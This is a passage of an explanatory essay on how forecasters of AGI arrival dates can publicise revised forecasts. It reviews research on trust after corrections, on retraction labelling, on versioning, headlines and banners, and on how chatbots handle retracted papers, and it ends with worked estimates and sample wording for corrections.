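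In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, a 2015 conference poster, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle report that people trusted an expert who narrowed a predicted range of warming more than one who widened it. Forecasters who widen a range because they realize they were overconfident may therefore be trusted less than those who narrow one.

### Saying in advance that the number may change

Governments had to revise forecasts in public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner tested whether it helps to admit uncertainty beforehand, in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Downplaying the uncertainty in projections could increase support for policies based on them in the short term. But when people learned that projections had reversed, the increase could shrink, and trust in science could fall. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts.

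In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues studied how trust changes when a finding is completely reversed. The 800 participants read a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation. One group read only that, and three groups also read that the finding was uncertain, with or without a reason. Then everyone learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had mentioned the uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm. Batteux and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomised trial, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. When conflicting information arrived, people who had read confident messages about a vaccine lost more trust in the communicator, and more of their intention to get vaccinated, than people who had been told about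 the uncertainty.

The closest study to a revised forecast is *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns. In December 2020 they told 2,165 people in Britain how safe or how effective a hypothetical vaccine was likely to be. Some people saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range, and some saw the figure, the range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, all the participants were told that real-world results were at the bad end of that range.

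At first, the range didn't reduce willingness to have the vaccine, though people who read the longer explanation about safety rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the single figure. The difference for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say they had expected the new result.

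The benefit was narrower than this may suggest, because the range did little to maintain people's ratings of the vaccine itself. The bad news was also mild. The rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000, which many people may have seen as much the same, and willingness to have the vaccine fell by only 0.14 points on average. The sample was also unusually keen on vaccines.

A numerical range seems to be a fairly safe way to express doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people in which a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which vague words, unlike numbers, reduced trust in the source.

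But AI forecasters usually give a range for a different quantity. A statement that AGI will probably arrive between 2027 and 2045 gives a range for the arrival date, not for how far the forecaster's median might move by next year. The median could jump from 2028 to 2033 without leaving the range, and readers would still be surprised. To get the protection found in these studies, a forecaster would probably also have to give a range for the revision, for example "I expect this median to move by a year or two, in either direction, over the next twelve months". Kokotajlo came close in December 2025, when he wrote that he expected to shorten his timelines at his next review.

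### The corrections dilemma

These experiments involve new data, and nobody in them has to admit to a mistake. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, tested an outright retraction. It showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The CBC had actually run this story, and the *New York Times* had built a podcast on it, but both later retracted it. A separate survey had suggested that very few participants would know about the retractions.

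Participants rated how much they believed the claim and how much they trusted the CBC, then saw a second feed. Depending on the group, this feed contained a retraction by the CBC, a message from a third party questioning the story, both in either order, or neither. The effects below are on four-point scales, compared with the group that saw neither.

| Second feed | Gain in accuracy of belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
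|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Third party's criticism | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Without any correction, 63.3% of participants thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. Criticism reduced that to 53.2% and the CBC's own retraction to 19.0%, so the retraction persuaded about 70% of those who would otherwise have believed it. The loss of trust was much smaller, equivalent to about one person in nine moving down one step on the scale.

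The two sources are harder to compare than they look, because their messages said different things. The CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short of its standards, while the critic only asked why two news organisations had relied on such a source. Freitag and colleagues point out that critics can rarely prove a story false, so the difference is realistic. But a critic with strong evidence might do much better than 0.16. Adding the critic's message to the retraction made people's beliefs less accurate than the retraction alone did, perhaps because it confused them.

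Based on the table, an outlet that cares only about trust would do best to stay silent about a mistake. If nobody notices the mistake, the outlet loses no trust. If a critic does notice, trust falls by 0.06 points when the outlet stays silent and by 0.14 when it admits the mistake after the criticism. Admitting the mistake therefore lowers trust by a further 0.08 but makes readers' beliefs more accurate by 0.41, so the public benefits while the outlet is worse off. Trust also fell most among people who had trusted the media most to begin with, the readers an outlet would least like to lose.

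Forecasters face a milder version of this dilemma, since most of their corrections are updates that don't admit error. The losses in the snow experiments are a better guide to updates. The dilemma applies to corrections of errors, such as Lifland's unannounced repairs to the timelines model.

### Reputation after admitting an error

Opinion surveys that Freitag and colleagues review suggest that people value news organisations that admit mistakes. But in a Swedish experiment, readers didn't trust a story more when it carried a correction to the cost of a water park. People may say they admire such admissions without trusting the next story more. These findings are about news organisations, and people may be more forgiving of an individual researcher who admits a mistake.

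For scientists, the best evidence so far is Lu and colleagues' finding that authors who reported their own errors kept their citations, which points in the opposite direction from the CBC experiment. The finding draws on years of real citing behaviour, but it can't separate the effect of owning up from the effect of having made an innocent mistake. The researchers doing the citing are also specialists who know how easily errors happen, and the general public may judge differently.

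Most of the other evidence comes from one-off surveys. Kreps and Kriner, Dries and colleagues, Stedtnitz and colleagues, and Freitag and colleagues all measured trust soon after people read the message, and none checked weeks later whether the loss had lasted. The snow experiments gave students far more practice, but within a single session. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, recommends measuring long-term responses for this reason. The losses could fade, as the effects of corrections sometimes do, or add up over several revisions. Outside the laboratory, forecasters also lose trust only with people who notice the change. They would lose more by sending the new date to everybody who saw the old one, so they have some incentive to let the correction go out quietly.

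A good record should eventually favour people who revise. Atanasov (2021) and four co-authors, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, found that the more accurate real forecasters tend to update often and in small steps. But judging forecasters by their record requires outcomes, and the main forecasts about AGI don't have theirs yet. Burgeno and Joslyn cite evidence that people take consistency between two estimates as a sign of skill, and for now consistency is one of the few things an ordinary reader can check about an AGI forecaster.

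## Banners, versions, footnotes and reissued headlines

A footnote is the least visible of the four correction formats, and a reissued headline is the most visible. The less visible formats mostly fail to reach people who saw the old date and didn't check back, though they can help people who look the forecast up later.

### Banners

A banner can reach both returning and first-time visitors to the original page. Websites often put notices above the title, which is probably a poor place for them. For *Where readers look, and what they miss*, researchers tracked the eyes of 88 people looking at Facebook posts and news stories in a laboratory. Most never looked at anything above the start of the article text or the main image, whichever was higher on the page. Neither the story's topic nor small changes to the page design made a difference.

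The experiment was small and used common news layouts, so a brightly coloured box might do better. Still, a banner is probably safest in the first lines of the text, where people start reading. Patel's "as of June 2025" appears there, while the note in *AI 2027* about the modal year comes several paragraphs later.

Journals have been labelling retracted articles for decades, but they do it inconsistently. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, checked 150 retracted articles on publishers' websites, three from each of 50 journals. An international committee of medical editors makes seven recommendations for reporting a retraction, such as labelling the abstract and linking it to the notice. The journals had followed all seven for only 70 articles (47%). Labels appeared between the citation and the abstract on 89 articles, in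 the title on 44, above the title on 33 and at the bottom of the page on four. Nine articles had no label.

Suelzer and colleagues proposed adding "Retracted:" to the title of every retracted article. A label in the title is hard to miss, and reference managers copy it along with the rest of the record. Forecasters could add a similar label and keep the original title. For example, "AI 2027 (dates since revised)" would have been accurate from the first revision onwards, whichever way the dates moved next.

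Labels also get lost between websites. In the same sample, the database Scopus had labelled only 73 of 146 articles, and Web of Science only 82 of 138. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for one author's papers about five months after their retraction, in which Medline identified 94% as retracted and Embase 6%. Labels are also missing from publishers' own sites, where *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found no mark on more than 20% of the full texts.

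People reading a copy of a forecast won't see a banner added to the original page. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, checked 46 retracted articles on Covid-19 and found unmarked original versions of 27 still online, 15 of them in full. At least 60 websites had the full text of one article that claimed a link between 5G and the disease. *AI 2027* also exists as a PDF, a video and several interviews, and a banner on its website doesn't change those versions.

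A forecaster can add a banner in a few minutes and lose very little trust, since few of the original readers will see it. But a banner that gave only Kokotajlo's January 2026 median would have been wrong by April, so it should also link to a page that the forecaster keeps current.

### Versions

With versioning, people who follow an old link get the new text whether or not they notice the change. That removes the main weakness of a banner, but people who remember the old date may not realise that a new one has replaced it, or why.

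arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside journal publication, works this way. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, each replacement gets a new version number, the site displays the latest version by default, and the older ones stay available. Authors can't quietly alter a paper, because any change to it creates a new version with a new date. *To replace an article* asks authors to explain what they changed, and warns that otherwise "readers will generally assume the worst".

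These rules suit papers that change once or twice, but work badly for forecasts revised every quarter. arXiv emails its subscribers a daily list of papers, but leaves out revisions after version 5. A forecast revised every three months would reach version 6 after 15 months, and the emails would omit that version and all later ones. Regularly updated reviews also stay under their original listing, which may be several years old, and this is why Epoch AI's 2024 dates appear under 2022.

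F1000, a publisher that lets authors revise articles after publication, does more to draw attention to changes. F1000's *Article versioning* requires authors to describe every change in up to 300 words, which appear beneath the abstract. Anyone who opens an older version sees a notice that a newer one exists. F1000 also labels versions "Revised" if they mainly respond to reviewers and "Update" if they add new developments. A forecaster could use similar labels to separate error fixes from updates.

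Do citations follow the newest version? Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Citation of updated and co-published Cochrane Methodology Reviews*, studied six reviews of research methods from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health care and updates them. Authors went on citing all six originals after the updates came out. One original received 485 citations in the next five years, against 105 for its update. The median numbers of citations in each year show a slow handover:

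| Year, counting the year of the update as the first | Updated versions | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 20 |
| Second | 14 | 24 |
| Third | 18 | 19 |
| Fourth | 21 | 13 |
| Fifth | 30 | 10 |

Some of the early gap is unavoidable, because most papers published in the first year were written before the update. The harm was also probably small, since five of the six reviews had a single update that left the conclusions unchanged, so citing the old version misled nobody about the result. The sixth review's conclusions did change. Its original received only 18 citations in the five years, while its three updates received 333 in total. One review is weak evidence, and three updates had more chances to be cited than one would, but people may move to a new version sooner when the conclusions change.

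Authors also readily switch to citing a new version when it has more prestige. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) notes that once a journal publishes an arXiv paper, most later citations go to the journal version. Revised forecasts rarely gain prestige this way, and the new date usually appears somewhere less prominent than the old one.

The International AI Safety Report publishes its updates as separate documents. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the first "Key Update", *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in October. In its foreword, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The *Second key update* (2025) came out in November, and the next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026.

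Separate documents with their own titles and dates give journalists something new to report and let authors cite exactly the edition they mean. But somebody has to add a notice to the old edition, and readers have to check that the two editions cover the same ground. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so a topic may have disappeared without any change in the evidence.

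A date alone doesn't explain a change. The Australian government's copy of the second update gives a publication date of November 25, 2025, and an "updated" date of June 1, 2026. Readers can't tell from those dates whether the findings changed or someone just fixed a link.

Versioning takes a forecaster more work than adding a banner, since each version needs a note on what changed and an archive of earlier versions. It is practical for a model or a paper, but updating a story like *AI 2027* this way would mean rewriting the plot.

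### Footnotes

A footnote reaches people who read the passage it corrects and then read the note. It is the most precise format because it can identify a single changed number in a paragraph whose argument is otherwise unchanged.

Retraction notices in Wikipedia's reference lists often appear years late. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia articles. Editors had mentioned the retraction from the start in 28% of cases. The other 72% needed repair, either because the paper was retracted after it was cited or because an editor cited an already retracted paper without a warning. These citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years.

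The researchers counted a citation as repaired only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the text. They didn't count the notices that a program called RetractionBot automatically adds to reference lists, because people who don't read the list won't see them. But editors did repair citations sooner once the bot had flagged them, so a note at the end can alert whoever maintains a page even if ordinary readers miss it. Lifland's dated remarks in the *AI 2027* supplements probably work in a similar way, helping critics who check the model but going unseen by most people who know the story.

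The position of a correction may also affect what people think of it. In an experiment, 386 people read online news from either the New York Times or Yahoo.com, with corrections in different places. Placement changed their judgements of credibility and importance, but the effect depended largely on the outlet. They also paid more attention to the correction when the news came from Yahoo.com, although they thought it less reputable. If people skim corrections from sources they trust, a respected forecaster's footnotes might be easier to overlook, though one experiment with two outlets is weak evidence for that.

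Adding a footnote reduces trust by almost nothing at first, which makes it tempting. The forecaster may lose trust later if a critic finds the footnote and asks why the forecaster said nothing. Lifland had to apologise for his quiet model update in 2025. In the CBC experiment, though, admitting a mistake after criticism reduced trust only slightly more than admitting it unprompted, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

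### Reissued headlines

A reissued headline goes to people who aren't looking for it. It can reach anyone who still follows the channel that carried the original, including people who see the title in a feed and never open the story. (X's notices to people who shared a post do something similar for single posts.)

The CBC experiment is also the closest test of this format. Participants saw the retraction in the same kind of simulated Twitter feed as the original story, and it persuaded most of those who would otherwise have believed the claim. But the researchers put the retraction in everybody's feed, so the experiment didn't measure how many people a real retraction would reach.

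Cochrane reviews provide some evidence on reach. Other journals had republished four of them, usually in a shorter form. Over the next five years, these four received a median of 177 citations, counting both versions, compared with 75 for 11 reviews that had appeared only in Cochrane's own database. The copies accounted for about 31% of the citations to the four, and the Cochrane versions were also well cited. A second outlet may have drawn attention to the originals, or journals may have chosen reviews that people were going to cite anyway, but four reviews are too few to tell.

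Forecasters control only some of the channels that carried their original forecasts. Patel could use his own site and podcast feeds again, but the AI Futures Project couldn't make newspapers report its new dates, or report them correctly. A forecaster who wants the press to cover an update therefore has to supply a headline that stays accurate when shortened, unlike the forum title that dropped the word "median" from Cotra's revision.

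The new date also has to be in the headline. People who saw only Patel's November 2026 headline learned that he expected AI research to speed up, but not by what date.

This format loses the most trust because more people notice it. The loss may also spread beyond the forecaster to the news in general. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) describes two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Fact-checks in different formats, such as those with added information about how journalists had checked the claim or with more arousing images, were about equally good at reducing false beliefs. But people who read political fact-checks trusted the news less than those who didn't, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own politics. People who liked the 2027 date because it confirmed their fears, or its postponement because it confirmed their doubts,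 might also trust the news less when the date next changes.

Prominent corrections also lose their effect with repetition. If the AI Futures Project had sent each of its regular updates to everyone who had seen the original forecast, people would probably have learned to ignore the messages.

### Search engines and chatbots

Some people find an old forecast months later through a search engine or chatbot and never see the page it came from. An outdated summary can stay prominent in search results for years. Schneider, Woods and colleagues cite a one-page summary of a fraudulent blood pressure trial, written for American family doctors in 2003. The journal that published the trial retracted it in 2009, but when they wrote in 2021, the summary was still prominent in search results and didn't mention the retraction.

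Nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots give a forecaster's latest predicted date, but several groups have tested them on retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no web access, which many chatbots do have. They wrongly classified the paper as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases, although every retraction was at least nine months older than the newest text in their training data.

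The models' explanations often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that they were relying on the text in front of them and not on what they had learned in training. Further support comes from three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, which were accidentally included in a comparison set of supposedly sound articles. When the models were given the full texts, they got eight out of nine answers right. All three models also flagged the same 14 of the 161 papers, when chance would have produced about 0.5, so the training data probably reflected a few famous retractions.

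Web access helps, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025, leaving "retracted" out of the titles they entered. They asked five questions about each article, from a general overview of its topic to the reason for its retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools made for researchers did not get all five right for any article.

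Results varied just as much in other tests. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and noted the retraction in 47 of them, while Grok 3 used one in 69 and noted the retraction in 32. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, turned the title of one retracted paper into a question for several research tools. Some flagged the retraction, and others summarised the paper as if it were sound.

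Chatbots can also invent retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list that included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, the anaesthetist behind many fraudulent trials. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly called almost 18% of his sound ones retracted. For sound papers by other people called Boldt, the figure was about 4.5%. Perhaps his reputation partly influenced their answers. Chatbots might similarly report changes that never happened when asked about a forecaster known for changing dates.

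Most of these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Better retraction data also helps. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. One tool, Consensus, cited 18 of the papers without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, and in August Consensus cited only five, according to the excerpt on beSpacific.

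Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested whether labels help, using 59 official corrections to mistakes in published European Union laws. Gracia showed five language models each original passage beside the corrected one and asked which applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models did so at least 99% of the time.

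The labelled test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and it doesn't show what effect labels in training data would have. Gracia also co-founded a company that makes related tools, and an AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers. But the result makes sense, because you can't tell from the wording alone which of two versions of a law is current, or whether "AGI by 2028" or "AGI by 2030" is the current forecast.

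For a forecast, the label could be a short record in a standard format that software can read, attached to both the old page and the new one. Here is an invented example:

| Field | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AGI | AGI |
| Statistic | Median | Median |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown | No deliberate slowdown |
| Date given | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Forecast made | April 2025 | December 2026 |
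| Replaced by | Link to the new forecast | Nothing yet |

The record on the old page matters most, because a search for the famous forecast will find that page. The first three rows would let software, or a journalist, check that the two dates describe the same thing. A chatbot with this record would have had the information to avoid comparing a modal year with a median. Copies made before the forecaster added the record wouldn't have it, and developers would have to build their tools to look for it. Somebody would also have to collect the records, as Retraction Watch does for retractions.

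### A million original readers

This example compares a banner with a reissued headline for a hypothetical million people who saw the original. All the numbers are invented, and the last fraction in each calculation combines believing, remembering and using the new date.

With a banner, 5% of them return to the page, 30% of those notice the banner, and half of those update:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 7,500.

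With a reissued headline, 20% see it, 80% of those register the new date, and 40% of those update:

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 64,000.

The headline does about eight and a half times as well, even though a smaller share of the people who take it in change their minds. The fractions differ in how far each could plausibly be from the figure above:

| Format | Fraction | Low and high values | Readers who update |
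|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | Return to the page | 1% to 10% | 1,500 to 15,000 |
| Banner | Notice it | 10% to 60% | 2,500 to 15,000 |
| Banner | Update | 30% to 80% | 4,500 to 12,000 |
| Headline | See it | 2% to 40% | 6,400 to 128,000 |
| Headline | Register it | 50% to 95% | 40,000 to 76,000 |
| Headline | Update | 20% to 70% | 32,000 to 112,000 |

The share who see the headline matters most, and it is also the figure that a forecaster is least able to guess. If nothing else changes, the headline beats the banner as long as more than

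7,500 / (1,000,000 × 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 2.3%

of the original readers see it. A post that goes only to a few thousand blog subscribers could fall short of that. For the banner to match the headline, about 43% of the original readers would have to come back to the page, which is hard to imagine for a story that most of them read once.

Garbled coverage reduces the headline's advantage over the banner but doesn't remove it. If a third of the 64,000 come away with a wrong new date, as many readers of the January stories may have done, about 43,000 have the right one, which is still more than five times as many as with the banner. But the other 21,000 may hold a new belief that is worse than their old one.

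Doing both adds little for the original readers. If the two groups overlap only by chance, about 71,000 people update. The banner is more useful for newcomers, who aren't part of the million. If 100,000 people visit the page for the first time over the next year and the banner works on them at the same rates, 30,000 notice it and 15,000 leave with the new date, twice as many as among the original readers.

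### The formats side by side

| Format | Whom it can reach | Most relevant evidence | How it fails | Cost to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | Anyone who opens the original page | Most people in an eye-tracking study never looked above the article text or main image | People don't return; copies lack it | A few minutes, plus upkeep |
| Versioning | Anyone who follows an old link | Authors kept citing the originals of all six updated Cochrane reviews | Old copies survive; readers may not notice the change | Change notes and an archive |
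| Footnote | People checking that passage | Unrepaired Wikipedia citations of retracted papers lasted a median of 3.7 years | Few people read it | Almost nothing, unless a critic finds it first |
| Reissued headline | Anyone the original channels still reach | A retraction in the same simulated feed cut belief from 63% to 19% | Other outlets ignore it or garble it | Some trust among everyone who notices |

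Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI has moved from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. The headline could be:

> Even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, not 2028, in our new forecast

The first 35 characters of the title contain the event, the probability and the new date, so they remain if a website cuts the title short. "Even odds" replaces "median" for people who don't know the word. The title includes the old date because people replace a number more easily when they see it beside the new one.

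A banner for the original page, as the first paragraph of its text, could be:

> Updated December 2026: we now think there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. When we published this page in April 2025, we thought there was a 50% chance by the end of 2028. We moved the date because AI has sped up research less than we expected. We haven't changed the text below. We review our forecast every three months, and the date could move by a year or two in either direction. Our latest forecast is here.

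The new date is in the first sentence because some people will read no further. The reason in this draft is invented and describes an update. If part of the two-year move came from a mistake, the forecaster should report that part separately, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with their bug.
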